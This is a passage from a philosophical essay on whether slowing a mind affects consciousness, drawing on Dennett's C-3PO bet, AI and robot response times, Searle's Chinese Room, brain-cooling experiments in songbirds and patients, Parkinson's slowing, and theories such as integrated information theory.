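These cases are the best reason so far to think that changing the speed of a mind could do more than delay it. But the effect depends on changing some rates and not others. The governor's arms drop because gravity is as strong as ever. If a computer simulated the governor, gravity included, at a thousandth of normal speed, the simulated arms would stay up and the simulated engine would run steadily. The examples therefore give us much more reason to worry about slowing part of a brain, or a whole brain in a world that runs at normal speed, than to worry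 about Ruth.

### How computationalists answer

According to Ritchie and Klein, Weiskopf replies that timing is an implementation detail, which a computational explanation can leave out. This reply works best for tasks such as mental arithmetic, where a slow answer is as correct as a quick one. It is less convincing for catching a cup, because someone who closes her hand a second late hasn't caught it.

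Miłkowski gives time a larger role in computational explanation. Psychologists have found that when people judge whether two drawings show the same object, they take longer the further they would have to turn one drawing to match the other. This suggests that they mentally rotate the object. An abstract model of the computation gives the order of its steps but can't predict these delays, so he thinks that a computational explanation also has to describe the physical mechanism that does the computing. He compares the abstract model to an ordinary street map of Warsaw, which won't explain why he regularly walks several hundred metres north, because it doesn't show the kiosk where he buys apples.

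Ritchie and Klein give the simplest answer. If the real-time behaviour of minds needs explaining, we can treat the brain as an embedded computer that has to meet deadlines. The critics' evidence then supports explaining the mind as real-time computation and gives us no reason to abandon computational explanation.

A modern car's cruise control does a job similar to the governor's, using a digital chip that measures the speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the engine many times a second. It follows roughly the algorithm that Watt avoided, and it works because the chip is fast enough. If it corrected the speed only once every thirty seconds, the car would slow down on each hill and speed up on the other side. The task requires timely corrections, which a machine can make with or without discrete steps.

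Computation doesn't have to proceed in discrete steps. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks that philosophers have relied too heavily on intuitions about simple devices such as the governor. He suggests comparing minds with the MONIAC, an analog computer that used flowing water to model a national economy and, like the governor, changed continuously. Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, expects a full account of cognition to include both computational and dynamical ideas, and thinks the main problem is how structures that process information can emerge in a complex dynamical system.

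None of these replies shows that the brain is a computer. They show that its dependence on timing doesn't prove that it isn't one.

### A problem for the theory that a faster chip could solve

Timing could matter to consciousness without ruling out conscious machines, as Campero and colleagues explain. They sort fourteen objections to digital consciousness by level and by degree. The level is the aspect of a system that an objection concerns, which can be the outputs it gives for each input, the algorithm it uses, or its physical make-up. The degree is how much the objection would rule out. If a degree 1 objection is right, consciousness depends on something besides computational structure, but digital computers might still be conscious. If a degree 2 objection is right, there are serious practical obstacles to digital consciousness, and if a degree 3 objection is right, digital consciousness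 is impossible.

They class the importance of physical time as a level 2, degree 1 objection. If duration matters, functionalists have to enrich their idea of a computational process, but they don't have to give up on digital machines, because engineers can change how long a step takes. Engineers could use a faster chip if a mind needed at least a thousand steps a second, or add delays if it needed no more than that.

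Other objections based on how the brain behaves over time are much stronger. Campero and colleagues give degree 3 to the argument that consciousness depends on chaotic interaction between brain, body and environment, which digital computers can only approximate. They give the same degree to the claim that consciousness requires analog processing. Someone impressed by Watt's governor might hold either view, and a faster digital chip would not answer either objection.

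The classification also clarifies what we might learn from Block's nation of China. Campero and colleagues ask whether the lesson is that no system engineered for computing can be conscious, or only that a conscious system's computations must have a certain spacing and timing. On the second reading, the nation would be mindless, but a chip running the same machine table might not be.

All this assumes that timing matters to consciousness, which Ritchie and Klein don't show. A late pattern spoils Pac-Man because the game is meant to be played on a television. To apply their argument to consciousness, someone would have to say what an experience is for and when it is due.

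### Would Dennett win his bet?

In 1987 Dennett bet that an organic brain would be controlling anything like C-3PO, "locally or remotely", because he doubted that electronics would be fast enough. C-3PO is a talkative humanoid robot, so the bet covers conversation as well as movement.

Computers can now respond in conversation almost as quickly as people do. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-4o could respond to speech in as little as 232 milliseconds, and took 320 on average. The company's earlier voice system had averaged 2.8 or 5.4 seconds, depending on which language model it used. GPT-4o's average was close to the gap of about 200 milliseconds that Stivers and her colleagues had found between turns in human conversation.

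As with the Atari, acting too early is also a mistake. A system that speaks as soon as it detects silence will interrupt anyone who pauses to think, so it has to judge whether the other person has finished.

Robots have tighter deadlines. In February 2025 the American company Figure described Helix, a system that controls the upper body of a humanoid robot with two neural networks. Seven to nine times a second, a network with 7 billion parameters interprets the robot's camera images and people's instructions. A much smaller network, with 80 million parameters, uses the results to adjust the robot's movements 200 times a second. The designers gave the small network this job because the large one is too slow to control fingers directly.

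Google DeepMind divided its Gemini Robotics system, also described in 2025, in a similar way. A large model runs in a data centre, and a smaller component on the robot turns its output into movements. The company reported a total delay of about a quarter of a second between seeing and acting. The robot still received fifty commands a second, because the system worked out several movements at a time. A cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall from a table, so this robot would have about a fifth of a second left to move its hand, and a person would have little more.

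These figures weaken Dennett's reason for making the bet, but they don't show that he has lost it. In the companies' demonstrations, the robots put away groceries and folded paper, whereas C-3PO can find his way around unfamiliar places, hold a conversation while doing so, and run away when someone shoots at him. No demonstration showed a robot coping with a whole day of unplanned events, and a delay short enough for folding paper is no evidence that a robot has the judgement and reliability to do that.

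Driverless taxis are a better case against Dennett. An electronic computer drives them through city traffic in real time. But a taxi does only one kind of job, on roads designed for driving, so he could reasonably say that it lacks C-3PO's range.

Dennett's bet also covers robots controlled "remotely." The robotics company 1X began taking orders for its household robot Neo in October 2025 and said its staff could guide the robot from a distance through chores it hadn't learned. If such a robot impressed us while a person was guiding it, Dennett would win the bet.

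Nobody can settle the bet until something has C-3PO's abilities. But Dennett had speed in mind as the obstacle, and computers now meet many of the deadlines he thought they might miss. Anyone who took his side today would need a different reason, such as the difficulty of giving a robot enough common sense.

### Why Searle would not be impressed

Suppose Dennett eventually loses, and a robot with a digital computer in its head does everything C-3PO does. Searle considered a robot like this in 1980. He imagined himself inside it, receiving symbols from a television camera and sending out others that moved its arms and legs. He would be following the same kind of rules as before, without knowing what the symbols meant or that he was moving anything.

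A man working Figure's smaller network by hand would need about 160 million operations for each adjustment of the robot's movements, using the earlier estimate of two operations per parameter. At one operation a second, that would take him five years, but the robot needs the result within five thousandths of a second. It would fall over long before he finished, so by Ritchie and Klein's standard he is not performing its computing task. His ignorance is therefore weaker evidence that the robot lacks understanding than Searle supposed.

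But Searle's argument doesn't require him to be inside the room. He was willing to grant that a silicon device could match a brain in real time. Such a device would by definition meet every deadline, and he still thought it could lack a mind.

Real-time systems make it harder for Searle to say that symbols can mean anything we like. Campero and colleagues describe a circuit that gives 5 volts only when both its inputs are at 5 volts. It computes "and" if we read 5 volts as "true", and "or" if we read 5 volts as "false". Considered alone, the circuit fits both descriptions equally well. Ritchie and Klein argue that once a circuit is part of a working device, we can ask which of its operations help the device to meet its deadlines. They add that a rock can't land an aeroplane, even if someone can find a way of reading any program into its states.

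Searle could answer that the deadlines for landing an aeroplane matter only because people want to arrive safely. This answer is less convincing for an animal, which has to notice a predator in time whether or not anyone is watching, and perhaps for a robot that had to look after itself. Even then, he would say that getting out of the way is not the same as understanding the danger.

The airbag controller supports Searle's view that speed alone doesn't produce understanding. It meets a much tighter deadline than any speaker of Chinese does, but it doesn't know what a crash is. Dennett would agree, because he never thought speed was enough without the right program. He and Searle would still disagree about whether any program could produce understanding.

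## Slowed brains and theories that tie consciousness to physical time

Human brains also have to act on time, and illness can slow them down. In "Fast Thinking", Dennett asked whether people with Parkinson's disease and orthostatic hypotension (a drop in blood pressure on standing up) were demented or whether their brains were "just terribly slowed down but otherwise normal". He thought slowing alone would be just as crippling as dementia.

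If such patients exist, they are real counterparts of the slow twin. They would have the same thoughts as a healthy person in the same order, only later, and they could tell us about their experiences.

### Slow thinking in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, which slows patients' movements. It may also slow their thinking, a symptom doctors call bradyphrenia. According to *Phenomenology and management of cognitive and behavioral disorders in Parkinson's disease*, researchers have often reported bradyphrenia in these patients but haven't found it consistently. Depression and slow movement can both be mistaken for slow thinking. The slowing is clear only on demanding tests, where patients may be using a poor strategy rather than thinking more slowly.

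*Components determining the slowness of information processing in parkinson's disease* describes an attempt to separate the stages of a response by giving five reaction-time tasks to 48 patients and 53 healthy people. To see why several tasks help, suppose a healthy person takes 0.3 seconds to react to a light and 0.9 seconds to find a shape in a crowded picture. A brain that ran 20 per cent slower throughout would take 0.36 and 1.08 seconds, a delay of 0.06 seconds on the first task and 0.18 seconds on the second. If only seeing and moving were slow, the delay would be about the same in both tasks.

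The patients were slower in all five tasks, but the difference didn't grow exponentially as the tasks became harder. After adjusting for the simpler components of each task, the researchers found slower movement, perception and sustained alertness, but no difference in making decisions, searching a picture, holding back a response or ignoring distractions. These patients were not slow twins, because they seem to have had slow input and output while much of the thinking in between ran at normal speed.

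The study doesn't settle Dennett's question, because the patients had mild to moderate disease and their medication was working when the researchers tested them. That medication could have hidden some of their slowing or caused some of it. *Redefining Non-Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* reports that levodopa, the main Parkinson's drug, has inconsistent benefits for slowed thinking and may make some people's thinking less efficient.

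Dennett's two options also aren't exclusive. Slowing can appear up to five years before a diagnosis of dementia, according to *Reliability and validity of the Roche PD Mobile Application for remote monitoring*, so a patient may be slowed now and develop dementia later. Patients without dementia can also have trouble switching strategies. A patient who persists with a strategy that has stopped working is thinking differently, because a brain that was merely slow would switch to the same strategy as a healthy one, only later.

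### Cooling a bird's brain

Cooling slows most processes in neurons, so neuroscientists can change the speed of a small part of a brain. Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, did this with zebra finches. A male zebra finch repeats a motif that lasts between half a second and a second and is made up of syllables of about a tenth of a second each. The motif's length varies by only about 1 per cent from one performance to the next.

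Long and Fee fitted the birds with a tiny electric cooler over a region called HVC. This region sends signals to another, called RA, which drives the neurons that control the vocal muscles. Cooling HVC slowed the song in all ten birds, lengthening the motif by between 17 and 45 per cent. The syllables kept their order and sounded much the same. Every timescale of the song stretched by a similar amount:

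| Part of the song | Average stretch per °C of cooling | Stretch after cooling by 5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Details within a syllable | 2.9% | 14% |
| Time from one syllable's start to the next | 3.1% | 15% |
| Silent gaps between syllables | 3.7% | 19% |
| Time from one motif's start to the next | 3.2% | 16% |

Cooling RA by 10°C had no detectable effect on the song's timing, once Long and Fee allowed for some accidental cooling of HVC. But in anaesthetised birds, the same cooling reduced the spontaneous firing rate of RA neurons by a factor of about two and a half. So slowing one part of a brain need not slow what the brain does, if another part controls the timing.

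They suggest that HVC sets the pace through a chain of neurons in which each link sets off the next. Each HVC neuron that sends signals to RA fires a single burst of about 6 milliseconds at its own point in the motif. If a chain has 100 links and each takes 6 milliseconds to set off the next, the motif lasts 600 milliseconds. If cooling adds one millisecond to each link, the motif lasts 700 milliseconds, with the same events in the same order.

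This is close to slowing a computer's clock while it runs a program. It shows that a real neural process can slow down and still produce nearly the same result, as the thought experiments suppose. But the song ran at most 45 per cent longer, while the slow twin takes a million times as long, and no one measured whether the bird's experience changed.

### Cooling a speaker's brain

People can at least keep talking while part of their brain is cooled. In *Functional Segregation of Cortical Regions Underlying Speech Timing and Articulation*, Long, Katlowitz and colleagues (2016) studied patients who were awake during surgery for epilepsy or a brain tumour. The patients recited the days of the week or a short run of numbers while the researchers cooled a patch of the brain's surface by an estimated 6.6°C for about four minutes. Sixteen patients provided enough data to analyse.

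The results were less consistent than those for birdsong. Cooling stretched some part of the speech at 10 of the 39 sites, compressed it at 6, and had no significant effect on timing at 24. (These add up to 40, so cooling apparently did both at one site.) Where cooling affected the timing of individual sounds, vowels changed more than consonants.

Cooling Broca's region, on the left side of the brain, mostly changed the timing of speech, while cooling the nearby speech motor cortex mostly made words less clear. About twenty online listeners judged the clarity of each patient's words. One patient temporarily stopped speaking.

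Slowing a neural process can therefore delay an action, spoil it or speed it up, depending on where in the brain the slowing happens. The experiment measured speech, and we can't infer much about consciousness from it. The patients were awake, but most of each patient's brain stayed at its normal temperature, so the experiment doesn't show that a mind survives when the whole brain slows down.

### Why a whole brain won't slow evenly

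A simulated brain slows evenly because one clock controls every step, whereas a real brain's speed depends on many physical processes that temperature affects differently. Cooling by 10°C can make the gates that let charge into a neuron open about three times more slowly, while ions drift through the surrounding fluid only about 1.3 times more slowly. If one process normally finishes just before the other, cooling can reverse their order.

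*Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* reports an experiment on seven male canaries. Cooling HVC by up to 5°C stretched the song, but with further cooling many of the complex syllables broke into shorter pieces. *A circular model for song motor control in Serinus canaria* explains this with a loop of signals that leaves HVC and returns to it. In the model, cooling lengthens the bursts in HVC and also delays the returning signals. Together, these effects change the rhythm, so the bird sings a different song instead of a slower version of the same one.

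A brain with one slow part might also misjudge time, unlike Ruth, who counts the right number of minutes for her egg. In *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015) recorded neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, while rats judged whether intervals were long or short. The pattern of activity changed faster when a rat judged an interval to be long than when it judged the interval to be short, so a rat with only its striatum slowed might mistake a long interval for a short one.

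Cooling the whole brain eventually causes unconsciousness, usually once body temperature falls to around 30°C, seven degrees below normal. This is more likely to happen because the cold stops parts of the brain from working together properly than because it slows the brain to the point on Suber's knob where a mind stalls. If the whole brain slowed as HVC does, a seven-degree drop would make everything take only about 20 per cent longer. When surgeons cool anaesthetised patients to about 18°C, the brain's electrical activity usually stops altogether rather than continuing at a slower pace.

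So no experiment on a living brain has tested the absolute-speed claim, that consciousness stops below some fixed rate. Any reason for or against it has to come from theories of consciousness.

### Seth on living in time

A computation stays the same however long its steps take, but Seth thinks brains are different. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes him saying that for biological systems "time is physical, continuous and inescapable." The second law of thermodynamics implies that an organism left without energy will fall apart, so a living thing has to keep resisting decay. A cell can't put off its repairs for a thousand years and then carry on. Seth concludes that neural activity is tied to continuous time in a way that algorithms are not.

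This is part of Seth's case for biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) defends this view at length.

Continuous time doesn't require a minimum speed. A glacier, for example, moves continuously at a few centimetres a day. The need to resist decay sets only a relative lower limit, because an organism has to repair damage at least as fast as it occurs. The organism dies if only its repairs slow a thousandfold, but it survives if the damage slows too, as an arctic ground squirrel does when it hibernates with a body temperature just below freezing. This limit is a condition for staying alive, and the hibernating squirrel is probably not conscious, so Seth's argument doesn't support a minimum speed for consciousness itself. If he is right, Ruth isn't conscious at any clock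 speed, because the program that simulates her isn't alive.

A functionalist can reply that Seth is comparing a physical brain with an abstract algorithm. Physical computers also exist in continuous time. Most of them store each bit of working memory as an electric charge that leaks away, so the memory chip has to rewrite it about every 64 milliseconds. If we stopped the rewriting as well as the processor, Ruth would be lost almost immediately. To pause her for a thousand years, we would have to copy her onto something more durable.

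Seth could answer that engineers design computers so that the leaking makes no difference to the program. But much of what a cell does keeps it alive, and we can't easily separate that activity from its signalling. I think this is the stronger version of his argument, but he would need a further reason to think that consciousness comes from the part a program leaves out. Someone could also accept the argument without concluding that only organisms can be conscious. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner values his approach but argues that most of the properties he discusses might not be unique to living systems. An engineer might build a machine that had to maintain itself continuously.

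### Consciousness as an electromagnetic field

When a neuron fires, it moves electric charge, which creates an electromagnetic field. According to some theories, these fields are what is conscious. *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* surveys several of them, including Johnjoe McFadden's conscious electromagnetic information (CEMI) theory.

A field is appealing because it combines information in one place. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* gives the example of a computer that predicts the weather. Its last logic gate outputs "rain", which depends on everything the earlier gates did. But those gates worked at earlier times, so no physical thing ever contains all the information at once. A compass needle, by contrast, responds to the magnetism of the whole Earth. According to CEMI, consciousness is the experience of information combined in this way in the brain's own field. The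 field also affects behaviour by triggering neurons that are already close to firing.

It matters here exactly how we slow the brain. The voltage that a small current I produces in the surrounding tissue, at a distance r, is roughly

V = I/(4πσr),

where σ is how easily the tissue conducts electricity. Suppose the same charges move, but take a thousand times as long. The current falls to a thousandth, and so does the voltage. The brain's field becomes a thousand times weaker and probably has no useful effect on neurons. But if we slow everything, the ions in the tissue also drift a thousand times more slowly under the same voltage. Then σ falls to a thousandth as well, the two changes cancel, and the field is as strong as before. It just changes more slowly.

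A field theorist who wants a minimum speed would have to say that the rate of change itself matters. One possible candidate is the rate at which groups of neurons fire together. Researchers have linked consciousness with groups that do this 30 to 80 times a second, for about 230 milliseconds at a time. In a brain slowed evenly by a factor of a thousand, a rhythm of 40 cycles a second would become one cycle every 25 seconds, and each 230-millisecond burst would last nearly four minutes. If consciousness required the faster rhythm, the absolute-speed claim would be true. But the link comes from brains running at normal speed, where we can't tell whether the frequency matters or only the fact that the neurons fire together. The idea that consciousness is information in a field is, by itself, compatible with either answer.

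CEMI more clearly implies that the Chinese Room isn't conscious. The symbols are on paper, so no field combines them, and working faster wouldn't change that. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* calls current AI systems nonconscious too, although their chips are extremely fast. Field theorists can still call these systems intelligent. *Consciousness*, a defence of field theories, treats intelligence as something any suitable information-processing system can have, whatever it is made of.

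Functionalists reply with a dilemma. If the field affects which neurons fire, its effects are part of the brain's causal organisation, and a good enough simulation can include them. The simulated person would then say everything the original says. If the field affects nothing, it can't explain why people talk about their experiences. CEMI's defenders hold that the field does affect firing, and they can insist that a simulated field isn't a field. They then have to explain why a real field matters when a simulated one has all the same effects on thought and speech.

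Functionalists can also question whether a field combines information "at once". A field's influence travels no faster than light, which takes about half a nanosecond to cross a brain. A processor running at three billion cycles a second completes a cycle in less time.

### The time grain of integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) is the most useful of these theories for testing the absolute-speed claim because it includes a rule about time. According to IIT, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole, in a way that can't be reduced to the effects of separate parts. The measure of this is called φₛ.

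To calculate φₛ, we must first decide what counts as a part and how long a step lasts. The parts of a brain could be atoms, neurons or whole regions, and a step could last a microsecond or a second. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) says that the right choice, or grain, is the one that gives the highest φₛ, and it excludes all the others. In an example from *Only what exists can cause* (2022), if the right parts are small columns of 100 to 1,000 neurons, single neurons and larger regions don't count as parts of the conscious system.

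The definitions imply a verdict on an evenly slowed brain:

1. Choose a step of length τ. IIT describes the brain by the probability of each next state, given the present one. *Upper bounds for integrated information* (2023) sets these out in a table.
2. Now slow everything in the brain by a factor k. After a time kτ, the slow brain has done exactly what the original did in τ, so the table of probabilities is the same.
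3. The same table gives the same φₛ, so φₛ for the slow brain at kτ equals φₛ for the original at τ.
4. This is true for every choice of τ. The highest value is therefore the same for both brains, and only the length of the best step changes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brain's φₛ is 2 for steps of 10 milliseconds, 5 for 30 milliseconds and 3 for 100 milliseconds. The best step is 30 milliseconds, where φₛ is highest. If we slow the brain a thousandfold, φₛ has the same three values for steps of 10, 30 and 100 seconds. The best step is now 30 seconds, and φₛ is still 5.

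So IIT should treat the slowed brain as equally conscious and its experience as having the same content. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) states that a system's structure of causes and effects accounts for the content of an experience "with no additional ingredients", and slowing leaves that structure unchanged. A minute would feel like a minute, however long it took by our clocks. IIT gives each conscious system a time grain but sets no fixed minimum speed, and the grain doesn't depend on whether the system keeps up with its surroundings.

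A real brain might respond differently to cooling, because its parts would slow by different amounts and some might become less reliable. Reliability can affect which grain has the highest φₛ. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) analyses a system of two units in which a number p controls how deterministic they are. Treating the pair as one larger unit gives a higher φₛ than treating them separately when p is between 0.096 and 0.5, but not when p is lower. Cooling could similarly change both the grain and the amount of consciousness by altering the brain's causal connections rather than by slowing it.

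IIT allows slow brains to be conscious, but it gives little support to the idea that Ruth is. Campero and colleagues explain that for IIT the computer's physical connections matter, and an ordinary computer has a low value of integrated information at every grain because everything passes through components such as its central processor. They describe three tiny machines that count to eight in the same way and could run at the same speed, but differ in their wiring and causal structure. On this theory, changing the speed of Ruth's chip without changing its layout wouldn't affect how conscious she is.

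Functionalists agree with IIT about the slow brain but disagree about Ruth. They can point out that a machine whose signals only move forward, with no loops, has no integrated information. Yet such a machine can in principle produce any given set of responses, including complaints about a headache. If IIT is right, two systems can report the same pain although only one feels it. Searle would accept this, but functionalists think it separates experience from everything that gives us evidence of it.

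Kanai and Ma are more conciliatory. They agree that the right grain must come from the system itself, but leave open how to select it. Their argument about systems with the same organisation applies only once we have fixed a grain, so a functionalist needs some rule for choosing one, though not necessarily IIT's rule of the highest φₛ.

### Where one mind stops

Speed might also help explain why there are two minds in a conversation and not one. Suber recalls Douglas Hofstadter saying something like this. A neuron in your head passes information very quickly to your other neurons, and much more slowly, through what you say and do, to neurons in someone else's head. Perhaps this difference in rate is all that separates one mind from another. Suber says it was a casual remark and not a worked-out theory, but he thought it worth taking seriously.

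The difference is large. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, so they would carry 200 million signals a second if each carried only one. The linguist Christophe Coupé and his colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits a second. Suber inferred that selves would expand as technology let brains communicate faster, and that the size of a mind is limited because signals take longer to cross a larger one.

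The suggestion makes the speed of exchanges inside a mind matter only relative to the speed of its exchanges with other minds, so it doesn't rule out slow minds. If we slow one person a thousandfold, the signals between her neurons slow by that factor, but so do her speaking and listening. The ratio stays the same, so she is as distinct from her neighbours as before.

Speed can't be the whole explanation, though. Suber noticed that one of your neurons can reach particular neurons in your own brain, but can affect someone else's only in a general way. You can't choose which of a listener's neurons will respond to the word "hamburger". Ruth and her neighbour also run on the same computer, which can move data between their simulated brains as quickly as within either one. They are still two people, if anyone is there at all, because the program lets them influence each other only by talking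 and acting. A functionalist would say that this pattern of connections separates them, and that speed matters only because it usually goes with close connection.

Long and Fee's results in birds give the functionalist some support. When the researchers cooled HVC on only one side of the brain, the two sides stayed in step, and the song slowed by an intermediate amount but kept its normal sound. If the two sides had synchronised only at the start of each motif, they would have been more than a syllable out of step by the end. Long and Fee suggest that signals looping back through other brain regions synchronise the two sides at the start of each syllable. At least for singing, a few well-timed signals may do more to unite two halves of a brain than a high rate of exchange.

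Hofstadter's remark doesn't exclude a second mind in the Chinese Room. The man exchanges about one symbol a second with his paper, far slower than his neurons exchange signals but far faster than the room exchanges messages with the outside world. The man could be one mind and the whole room another. Suber thought that a mind built from computation would need a great deal of information with the right relations among its parts and, on Hofstadter's view, enough speed as well. But Suber denied that speed would ever be needed to get meaning from symbols. He argued that if meaning could come from computation at all, the information and its relations would be enough.
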